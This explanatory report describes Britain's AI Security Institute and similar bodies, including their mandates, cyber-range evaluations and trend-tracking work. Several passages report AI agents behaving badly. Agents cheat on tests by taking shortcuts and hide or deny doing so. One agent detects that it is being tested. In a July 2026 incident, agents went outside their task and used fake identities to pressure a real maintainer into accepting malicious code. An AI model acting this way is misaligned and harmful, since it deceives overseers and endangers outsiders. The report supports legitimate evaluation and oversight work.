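# Government AI security institutes and strategic-awareness units: what they do, how they are built and how they divide the work

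## What a government AI institute is, and how Britain's was set up

A government AI institute is a public body that employs scientists and engineers to study frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and to tell ministers and officials what those systems can do and what dangers they pose. Britain opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025. The United States, Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and others have since set up similar bodies. They differ a good deal in size, legal status and what their governments want from them, and much of the argument about them is over what governments should want.

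### Why governments wanted their own experts

In early 2023 most of the people with first-hand knowledge of frontier AI worked for the handful of companies that built it. British policy had left AI to existing regulators, who dealt with its uses rather than the underlying technology. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 raised doubts about whether that would be enough. The following year the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of three leading developers in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile of the institute, Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was improving faster and faster and would affect the state, the labour market and national security. He said the speed had surprised even them.

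Sunak's case for a public body was that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". A firm that will earn money from a model has a reason to judge it safe. But even if every firm were honest, a minister with no technical staff could not tell a well-supported safety claim from a weak one, and so could not make sensible policy based on either. Governments therefore looked for engineers rather than simply asking the companies for more paperwork.

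A team inside the state can also draw on knowledge that no university has. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the intelligence community to learn what attackers already do, so that it can relate a model's abilities to actual threats. Knowing that a model can write a certain kind of malicious software is of limited use without knowing whether criminals already have it.

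Hiring experts only partly closes the gap in knowledge between the institute and the companies. The Star reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train and build the top models. The AI Security Institute's *About* page, by contrast, advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies discuss their safety methods with the institute but not their training methods, though neither account is detailed enough to confirm this.

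### Mandate, evaluation, strategic awareness, regulator

A public body's mandate is the job its government has given it, along with the powers and limits that come with that job. Two institutes with equally good scientists can have very different effects if one can only advise and the other can issue fines.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a particular AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. In one evaluation, AISI staff gave a variety of models a large set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The results cover only those models and those requests.

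Strategic awareness is a different kind of work. It involves tracking and forecasting the course of AI as a whole so that a government can prepare, and its main product is briefings for decision makers. It draws on evaluations but also requires judgements about models that nobody has built yet. AISI has a team called Strategic Awareness.

A regulator applies legal rules and can act against those who break them, as Ofcom does under Britain's Online Safety Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some kind of harm from AI, but none coordinates them. AISI works alongside these regulators but is not one itself. In February 2026, a minister told a UK parliamentary committee that the institute adds a deeper understanding of models before their release and often speaks to Ofcom.

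### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which started work in April 2023 according to the OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, helped to found it and now chairs the institute. He had a stake in the industry, as people who know the technology well often do in such a young field. He was an early backer of Anthropic and, The Star reported, sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive".

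The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the AI safety summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Henry de Zoete, then the prime minister's adviser on AI, led both the summit and the institute's creation, according to *Henry de Zoete*, a profile published by the Oxford Martin School, where he later worked. The governments at Bletchley agreed that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung recalled in *Our First Year*. Ilott, the founding director, was a career official who had run the domestic team in the prime minister's private office. Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. From the start, the institute's staff, like these two leaders, combined knowledge of Whitehall and of the AI laboratories.

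The institute grew quickly, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). It had also announced a San Francisco office and a partnership with its new Canadian counterpart, and had publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Its first published test results covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own.

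Labour came to power two months later and kept the institute. At a committee hearing in November 2026, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham, by then the Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute and called it a "global asset".

### The change of name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) set out the reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee on science. He wrote that "security" better described an institute that worked on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought the word matched what the public would expect.

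Kyle added a criminal misuse team to do research with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those subjects went to other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI systems. The institute's remit still included the danger that AI systems might escape control. Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them.

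Accounts disagree on whether the change widened or narrowed the institute's remit. The OECD entry describes a broader mandate, while Adam Beaumont, who became interim director later that year, called it "a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*). Both are partly right, since the remit gained crime but lost bias and free speech. The first published tests, nine months earlier, had already covered cyber attacks, weapons-related science, safeguards and autonomy, and all four are still in the remit. For most of the researchers, the change seems to have affected the institute's name more than their work. It also shows how loosely the British mandate is fixed, since a minister changed it with a speech and an instruction and told Parliament by letter afterwards.

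The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large AI companies, took the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. AI Now's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), objected that such systems have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries can extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed any work on these risks, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear the systems for use before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation of the kind used in safety-critical industries, insulated from partnerships with industry.

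Kyle explained in his letter that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had been rising clearly for 18 months, and that the institute was to build a scientific basis of evidence about the most serious risks so that policymakers could keep the country safe. He described its work with the defence laboratory as assessing what advanced AI can do in areas of science that have both peaceful and military uses. Nothing in the letter makes the institute responsible for certifying chatbots for the armed forces.

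The institute's record since then also suggests that it does not simply approve the models it tests. By May 2026, The Star reported, it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Khlaaf has the stronger case on independence, though. Kyle's letter does not cover the institute's relations with industry, which have since grown closer. Beaumont listed a partnership with Google DeepMind, including shared data and joint publications, among the achievements of 2025. The institute also keeps much of its research private, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough its scrutiny is.

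### The institute in December 2026

AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government that supports the prime minister and the cabinet. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham broke up that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, assigns DSIT's work to other ministries, with AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute going to the Cabinet Office. As late as 30 November 2026, AISI's website still placed it within DSIT. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. This taskforce shares a name with the one of 2023 but is otherwise unconnected to it.

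Ministerial responsibility is split between two departments. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, attends cabinet and holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026). The Commons committee that has pressed hardest on AI safety shadows the business department. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director on 7 September to complain that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026). The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October.

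The institute describes itself as a directorate, which is a division of a ministry. A directorate has no legal existence apart from its department, so ministers can redirect or move it without a new law from Parliament, as they did in July. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers. It would still not regulate anyone, because the think tank believed enforcement would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted source of expertise. The move to the Cabinet Office instead brought AISI closer to the prime minister.

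AISI has no regulatory powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that "AISI is not a regulator", and Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI for it to enforce. AISI cannot fine a developer or stop a release, and it sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them.

De Zoete came back to run the institute in August 2026. Beaumont returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams (official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*). At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell warned about the pace of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*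 (2026). The institute's website listed them together as its directors at the time.

Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and is now vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The About page lists Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Between them, they have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

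In its research agenda the institute divides the dangers it studies into six areas:

- misuse of AI for cyber attacks
- science with both peaceful and harmful uses, chiefly chemistry and biology
- other criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that escape oversight
- the resilience of society as AI spreads through it
- the power of AI to manipulate or persuade people

Two further groups support all six. One works on the science of evaluation, and the other on getting the best performance out of a model, so that tests do not understate what it can do. Other researchers work on safeguards against misuse, methods for making models behave as intended, and ways of keeping control of models that do not.

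Staff counts vary by source and by whom they include. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff, and the institute uses the same figure. The Star's "roughly 100 employees" probably covers only that group, because the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of an AISI strategist in September 2026, reported that AISI had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years.

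Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, The Star reported. That is high for a British official but modest for a good AI researcher, and many of the staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some spoke of a government "tour of duty", which suggests they do not mean to stay for a whole career. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts recruitment among the institute's successes and calls its technical staff "its most critical asset". The parliamentary committee likewise said that access to talent and the companies' cooperation had made the institute's work possible.

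The institute says its funding is £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public supercomputers, in which more than £1.5 billion has been invested, and more than £15 million to give in grants to outside researchers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October ahead of the Budget, promised an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards. This is a lump sum with no stated period, so it can't be converted into a new annual budget. At the current rate, it would fund the institute for a little under two years.

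### Five views of what such a body is for

The institute names three ways in which its research is supposed to have an effect. It keeps decision makers informed, which it calls "state awareness"; it turns findings into international standards and protocols; and it acts as an independent technical partner to the companies, testing their models and pointing out weaknesses. Enforcing the law is missing from the list, and some people think it should be the main job. Across the various countries there are five views of what a government AI institute is for:

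- It should test models, so that the state has its own evidence of what they can do. AISI is the best-known example.
- It should warn ministers where AI is heading, early enough for them to prepare. AISI's Strategic Awareness team does this work.
- It should set standards for measuring and securing AI, which industry can then adopt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation comes closest to this view.
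- It should enforce the law, with powers to demand information and impose penalties, as the European Union's AI Office can.
- It should coordinate work that others carry out, or specialise in one part of it, as several smaller countries have chosen to do.

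## The case for testing models

The argument for building a government AI institute around evaluation begins with the developers' conflict of interest. A company has a commercial reason to judge its model safe, but it may also have a reason to exaggerate the dangers, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it thought the model so good at hacking that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics suspected exaggeration, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. AISI ran its own tests, so it could tell ministers that the model was a real advance on earlier ones.

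AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* puts testing first among the institute's three core functions, and covers testing before and after release. When a model is tested before release, the developer can still change it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. If testers find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, the developer can train the model to resist it and then check later versions for the same weakness. OpenAI says it did this for GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreak tests by its own staff and outsiders.

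A dangerous ability is harder to fix than a weak safeguard. Much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming and defending networks, so a developer would struggle to remove one without the other. The developer can more easily restrict who gets the model. Anthropic called Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Test results can give a government grounds to support such a restriction if they back up the company's claim, or to question the company's motives if they undercut it.

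### One evaluation, step by step

AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and has had to keep replacing its tests as models became too capable for them. Its staff began by questioning chatbots, moved on to short hacking puzzles, and then built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a person or an AI system can try to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests that used both puzzles and ranges.

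Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what part the AI would play. In the range tests, the imagined attacker already has access to a company's network and leaves the rest of the attack to the model. If the evaluators were instead worried about an amateur asking a chatbot for advice, they would have to include people in the test and measure how much better they did with the model's help.

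One kind of task is the capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system by exploiting a weakness in it. These puzzles are easy to mark, but each tests only a narrow skill, while a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. A second range, Cooling Tower, adds industrial control equipment.

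The evaluators then need access to the model, which requires the developer's agreement if the model is not yet public. Developers also let AISI switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. With the filters on, a low score might only show that the filters work, and the institute wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past them.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. AISI measures this budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for an attempt at the easier puzzles, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the ranges.

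The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones and scored each attempt by how many steps the model completed, as well as by whether it finished. This meant that a model that never took over the network could still show progress over its predecessor. Staff also read the transcripts to make sure the model had earned its score.

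AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a human about 20 hours, though timed attempts by experts would be better evidence. Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer and to the rest of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which turns them into advice for businesses.

Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle industrial equipment.

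AISI concluded only that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI added that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and it promised harder ones.

### The hardened network

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, did not last as long as its builders had hoped. They spent five months on it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike with AISI's earlier ranges, the designers planted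 no weak path for the model to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and its only goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The company's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote on X. The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

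The attacks were cheap. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These figures cover only the use of the model. A real attacker would also need a way into the target network and a version of the model without its safeguards.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) sets out the caveats that take up much of AISI's technical report. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's machines ran automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to attacks. One of the standard Windows defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A setup error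 also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world.

The missing defenders and the setup error matter most. An alert security team would have a good deal of time to notice a 15-hour attack, and the error let the models skip what should have been the opening stage. But the error can't account for the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and made no progress. The newer models must have been much better at the later stages. AISI also noted that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better software around them or a human to steer them.

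OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level of its own risk scale, and AISI said that its results supported the rating. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The Zero Energy results are evidence of the second ability, but weaker evidence of the first because Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

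AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, on a version that was not yet public. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, which left little time to alter it. The test's clearest public effect was on defenders. On the day AISI published, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risks. It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security updates faster, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

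### What can make a score wrong

A small computing budget makes a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. In work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, AISI found that evaluators need large computing budgets to see what recent models can do. In 2026 AISI showed that raising the limit changes how difficult a task agents can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve.

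Zero Energy shows how large the effect can be. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, whereas AISI had stopped some older models at 10 million on The Last Ones. With that 10 million cap, the typical successful attack on Zero Energy would have ended about a seventh of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure. So when evaluators compare an old model on a small budget with a new one on a large budget, they are partly measuring the difference in budgets.

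Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. For example, a model might search the internet for the answer or probe the scoring software to find the solution. The institute analysed cyber tests of five models, with 475 runs for each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is about 67 of its 475 runs. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, and AISI thinks developers' training methods explain much of the difference.

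When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts for cheating. That model can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimums. Staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result the institute publishes, and to the best of their knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the scores.

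Evaluators often lack the time for this checking before a release. AISI reported that cheating had significantly affected a GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Hamin and Edelman wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, has also encountered the problem.

Models may also work out that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems). Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, which would give any agent a strong clue that it was being tested. It also inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

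A model's suspicion that it is being tested is most problematic for tests of what the model tends to do, since good behaviour under observation may not carry over to ordinary use. It could also affect tests of ability if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Suspicion is harder to deal with than the other two problems. Evaluators can address those by paying for more tokens and reading more transcripts, but a more realistic test may still contain a clue they overlooked.

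### The incident of July 2026

Cyber tests can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026 AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had disabled the developers' filters, as usual, and had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On the morning of 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. They found that some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

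AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. This implies that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, included at least one such action, although most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. In the most serious case, that agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

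Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI says they did so because they were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits, but agents misbehaved in some runs with sound instructions too. When AISI first reported the incident, it was not certain at what point the agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that thinks everything around it is simulated might treat a real person as part of the exercise, in which case making tests more realistic would not be enough to keep outsiders safe.

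The institute points out that its own procedures caught the problem and that it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. AISI had also had a warning from an earlier test, which it described in a post on cheating published on 21 July. A mistake had made that test impossible to solve, and an agent had gone outside it too, running code on an external service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The institute responded by making its own systems more secure, but it still allowed later agents to reach other organisations' systems. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

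It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes the institute made with support from the NCSC. Agents now have tighter limits on internet access, each evaluation is monitored as it runs, and staff have reassessed how they design tests and test environments. These changes allowed the institute to resume most of its testing. Britain had run none of its own highest-risk cyber tests for about two months, while developers kept building models.

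The design checks still need improvement. After the incident, AISI promised to ensure that its tasks were correctly specified and that a model could solve them by the intended route. But the Zero Energy tests in November still had a setup error that opened an unintended route. Such mistakes are probably unavoidable in complex simulations, which is a good reason for the principle AISI (2026) adopted in its follow-up investigation that the test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

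The incident is a strong reason to contain tests better, but I don't think it is a reason to stop testing. AISI had never before seen such clear deception by an agent in the real world without specific prompting, and it now looks for similar behaviour in simulations, where the people are not real. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

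### What a result supports

A test is most informative when the model succeeds. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a success as a lower bound on ability, because it shows that the model can do at least that much. This assumes that the model did not cheat. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with a bigger budget or a better prompt.

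The version of a model that evaluators test also matters. A month after its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI published results for a newer version. Shah reported that it solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anyone who had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date by mid-May.

Different tests of the same model can also suggest different conclusions. Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the model defeated a hardened network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The two findings are compatible, since "hardened" can cover many arrangements and nobody was defending Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6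 Sol, and weakness at evasion would probably matter more on a network with an active security team.

A minister can conclude from Zero Energy that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and an accidental head start, took over one well-protected but unattended simulated network in all 12 attempts, usually at little cost. The threat to a bank also depends on whether its defenders could stop the model and whether criminals can get hold of what they need to try. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact. Sceptics described by Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. That is fair evidence against the most alarming forecasts but poor evidence about ability, because the model's safeguards and attackers' slowness to adopt it could also explain the lack of a catastrophe.

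Evaluators can combine many results into a trend line, but each point still depends on a particular model and set-up. Timing is another limit. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer's staff may give a new model difficult work and access to internal systems well before the company offers it to a government for testing.

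## The case for tracking trends and warning ministers

In 2021 Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments measure and monitor AI themselves. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* argues that the usual ways of governing a technology struggle to keep pace with AI. Whittlestone and Clark wanted public bodies to track what AI systems can do and what effects they have, so that officials would notice a dangerous ability or a harmful product early. Testing the latest models is part of that work, but it misses developments that no current model shows yet, which are the ones a government still has time to prepare for.

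How much time a government needs depends on what it wants to do. After nearly three years of consultation and drafting, Britain's Online Safety Bill entered Parliament in March 2022 and became law 19 months later. Parliament can move much faster in an emergency. It passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, but had little chance to examine the powers it was granting. Even in an emergency, a hospital can't replace its old computer systems in a week, nor can a ministry train specialists that quickly. If ministers wait until a test shows that a model can break into a hospital's network, this work will start too late.

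Early notice also lets officials make preparations that take little effort, such as drafting a bill without introducing it or agreeing in advance who would take charge in a crisis. Little is lost if the forecast turns out to be wrong, which partly answers the objection that AI is too unpredictable to plan for. But a false alarm that led to a bad law would be harmful, so forecasters need to tell ministers how sure they are as well as what they expect.

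### AISI's Strategic Awareness team

The fullest public description of the team comes from its job advertisements. In spring 2025 AISI wanted a research lead to work out how AI's abilities and effects might develop, and to follow events as they happened. It evidently considered explaining the research to ministers a separate job, because it advertised a second senior post in *Technical Engagement Lead- Strategic Awareness*. This person would decide what senior officials needed to hear and prepare the presentations, demonstrations and reports to tell them.

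By the autumn the team described its work more specifically. According to AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the team does "deep dives" on important uncertainties about where AI is heading, tracks indicators and warning signals, writes briefs for key decision makers, and helps with preparedness and policy. A deep dive is a quick study of a question that matters to policy, such as how AI might affect jobs or how humans might lose control of it. Researchers might review the literature, interview experts, run a survey or analyse evaluation results.

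An indicator is a quantity or event chosen in advance because a change in it would signal that a given development is near. Intelligence analysts have long listed the steps an army would have to take before invading, such as moving fuel and field hospitals to the border, and then watched for them. Choosing the list beforehand makes it harder to explain away each sign as it appears. The autumn recruitment notice listed experience of "national security indicators", forecasting and quantitative modelling, as well as the ability to build dashboards and explain technical ideas to non-specialists.

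Scenarios let officials plan for several futures without picking the most likely one. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its scenarios by how capable AI becomes. In one, AI progress continues, humans stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In another, progress also continues, but AI displaces many workers and most of the profits go overseas. Policy therefore matters even when the technical forecast is the same. Ministers cannot tell from a scenario alone which future is arriving, so the team also needs indicators.

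The vetting requirements suggest that some of the work involves secret material. The spring posts were largely limited to UK nationals, because applicants had to meet the criteria for Developed Vetting, the check for regular access to top-secret information. Developed Vetting usually requires at least ten years' residence in Britain, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The autumn notice asked for the lower Security Clearance, which requires at least two years' residence, and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting if necessary. This must have widened the field considerably, because many experts on frontier AI are not British. But a recruit with only the lower clearance may be unable to read the most sensitive intelligence about, for example, another country's AI programme.

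It is unclear whether the team still has the same name and remit in late 2026. AISI was advertising the research post in December 2025 with the remit unchanged, and still used "Strategic Awareness" as a label on its blog in April 2026. By November the label had gone from AISI's list of posts, but so had several other teams' labels, so this is weak evidence of a reorganisation. The careers page listed no technical research vacancies that month, for Strategic Awareness or any other team. The function has continued. AISI says its work includes informing policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks, and its directors publicly warned the prime minister in a letter that November.

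Other parts of AISI also look ahead. The government's Future of Work Unit has a research arm at the institute, and AISI used it for a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity. So a trend analysis published by the institute may not be the Strategic Awareness team's work.

### What experts thought was missing in 2025

*Understanding AI Trajectories*, published in October 2025, is certainly the team's work. In it, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked what stood between the AI systems of the time and ones that could automate most cognitive labour. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside AISI, and held a workshop with the institute's researchers. They then drew up eight indicators of progress, each with a first assessment of the evidence and suggestions for what else to look for.

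The study summarised in AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* concluded that AI could not yet automate cognitive work on a large scale. The summary discusses six weaknesses. Models did worse on tasks whose results are hard to check, on tasks that take people a long time, and in messy surroundings. They also made too many errors, learned too little on the job and produced few original ideas of scientific value. Heitmann and colleagues attributed much of the progress on these weaknesses to greater computing power, but were unsure how much of the remaining progress would need new ideas.

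Most of the experts AISI interviewed believed that larger versions of today's language models would be enough to reach this level, and few thought it would take a different kind of AI. Because they were not a cross-section of the field, ministers can't use the study to judge how likely the outcome is. The choice of experts still makes sense for a warning unit. If the majority are right, the government has the least time, so it needs to know what they would expect to see along the way.

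### What AI agents are equipped to do

AISI's Societal Resilience team has studied the tools created for AI agents. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* examined 177,436 of them, created between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools are software that lets a language model do more than write text, such as search a company's files or send an email. They came from public collections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

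Stein sorted the tools into those for reading data, those for analysing it and those for taking action. Most were for software development, according to Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage*, and there was a growing shift towards tools that act. The shift matters to a government because an agent's mistake is much more serious if it can make payments from a bank account than if it can only read the account.

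Public tools are only a sample of what agents use. A bank is unlikely to publish tools it builds for its own systems, and many published tools may have hardly any users. But a government can repeat this study at any time without any company's permission, and it can see, before harm shows up in crime or accident figures, that agents are gaining the means to act.

### Measuring the pace of hacking ability

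AISI's most useful numerical indicator tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains the method. AISI does not credit a team for the paper on its website, but the Cyber & Autonomous Systems team is the most likely author because it published the earlier tests of hacking ability.

The researchers first estimated how long each task in a set would take a human expert. They timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the whole set and calculated its time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself might take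 more or less time.

Finally, they fit an exponential curve to the best models over time, which gives a doubling time. All models get the same small budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. This keeps the comparison between old and new models fair, but it understates what the newest models can do.

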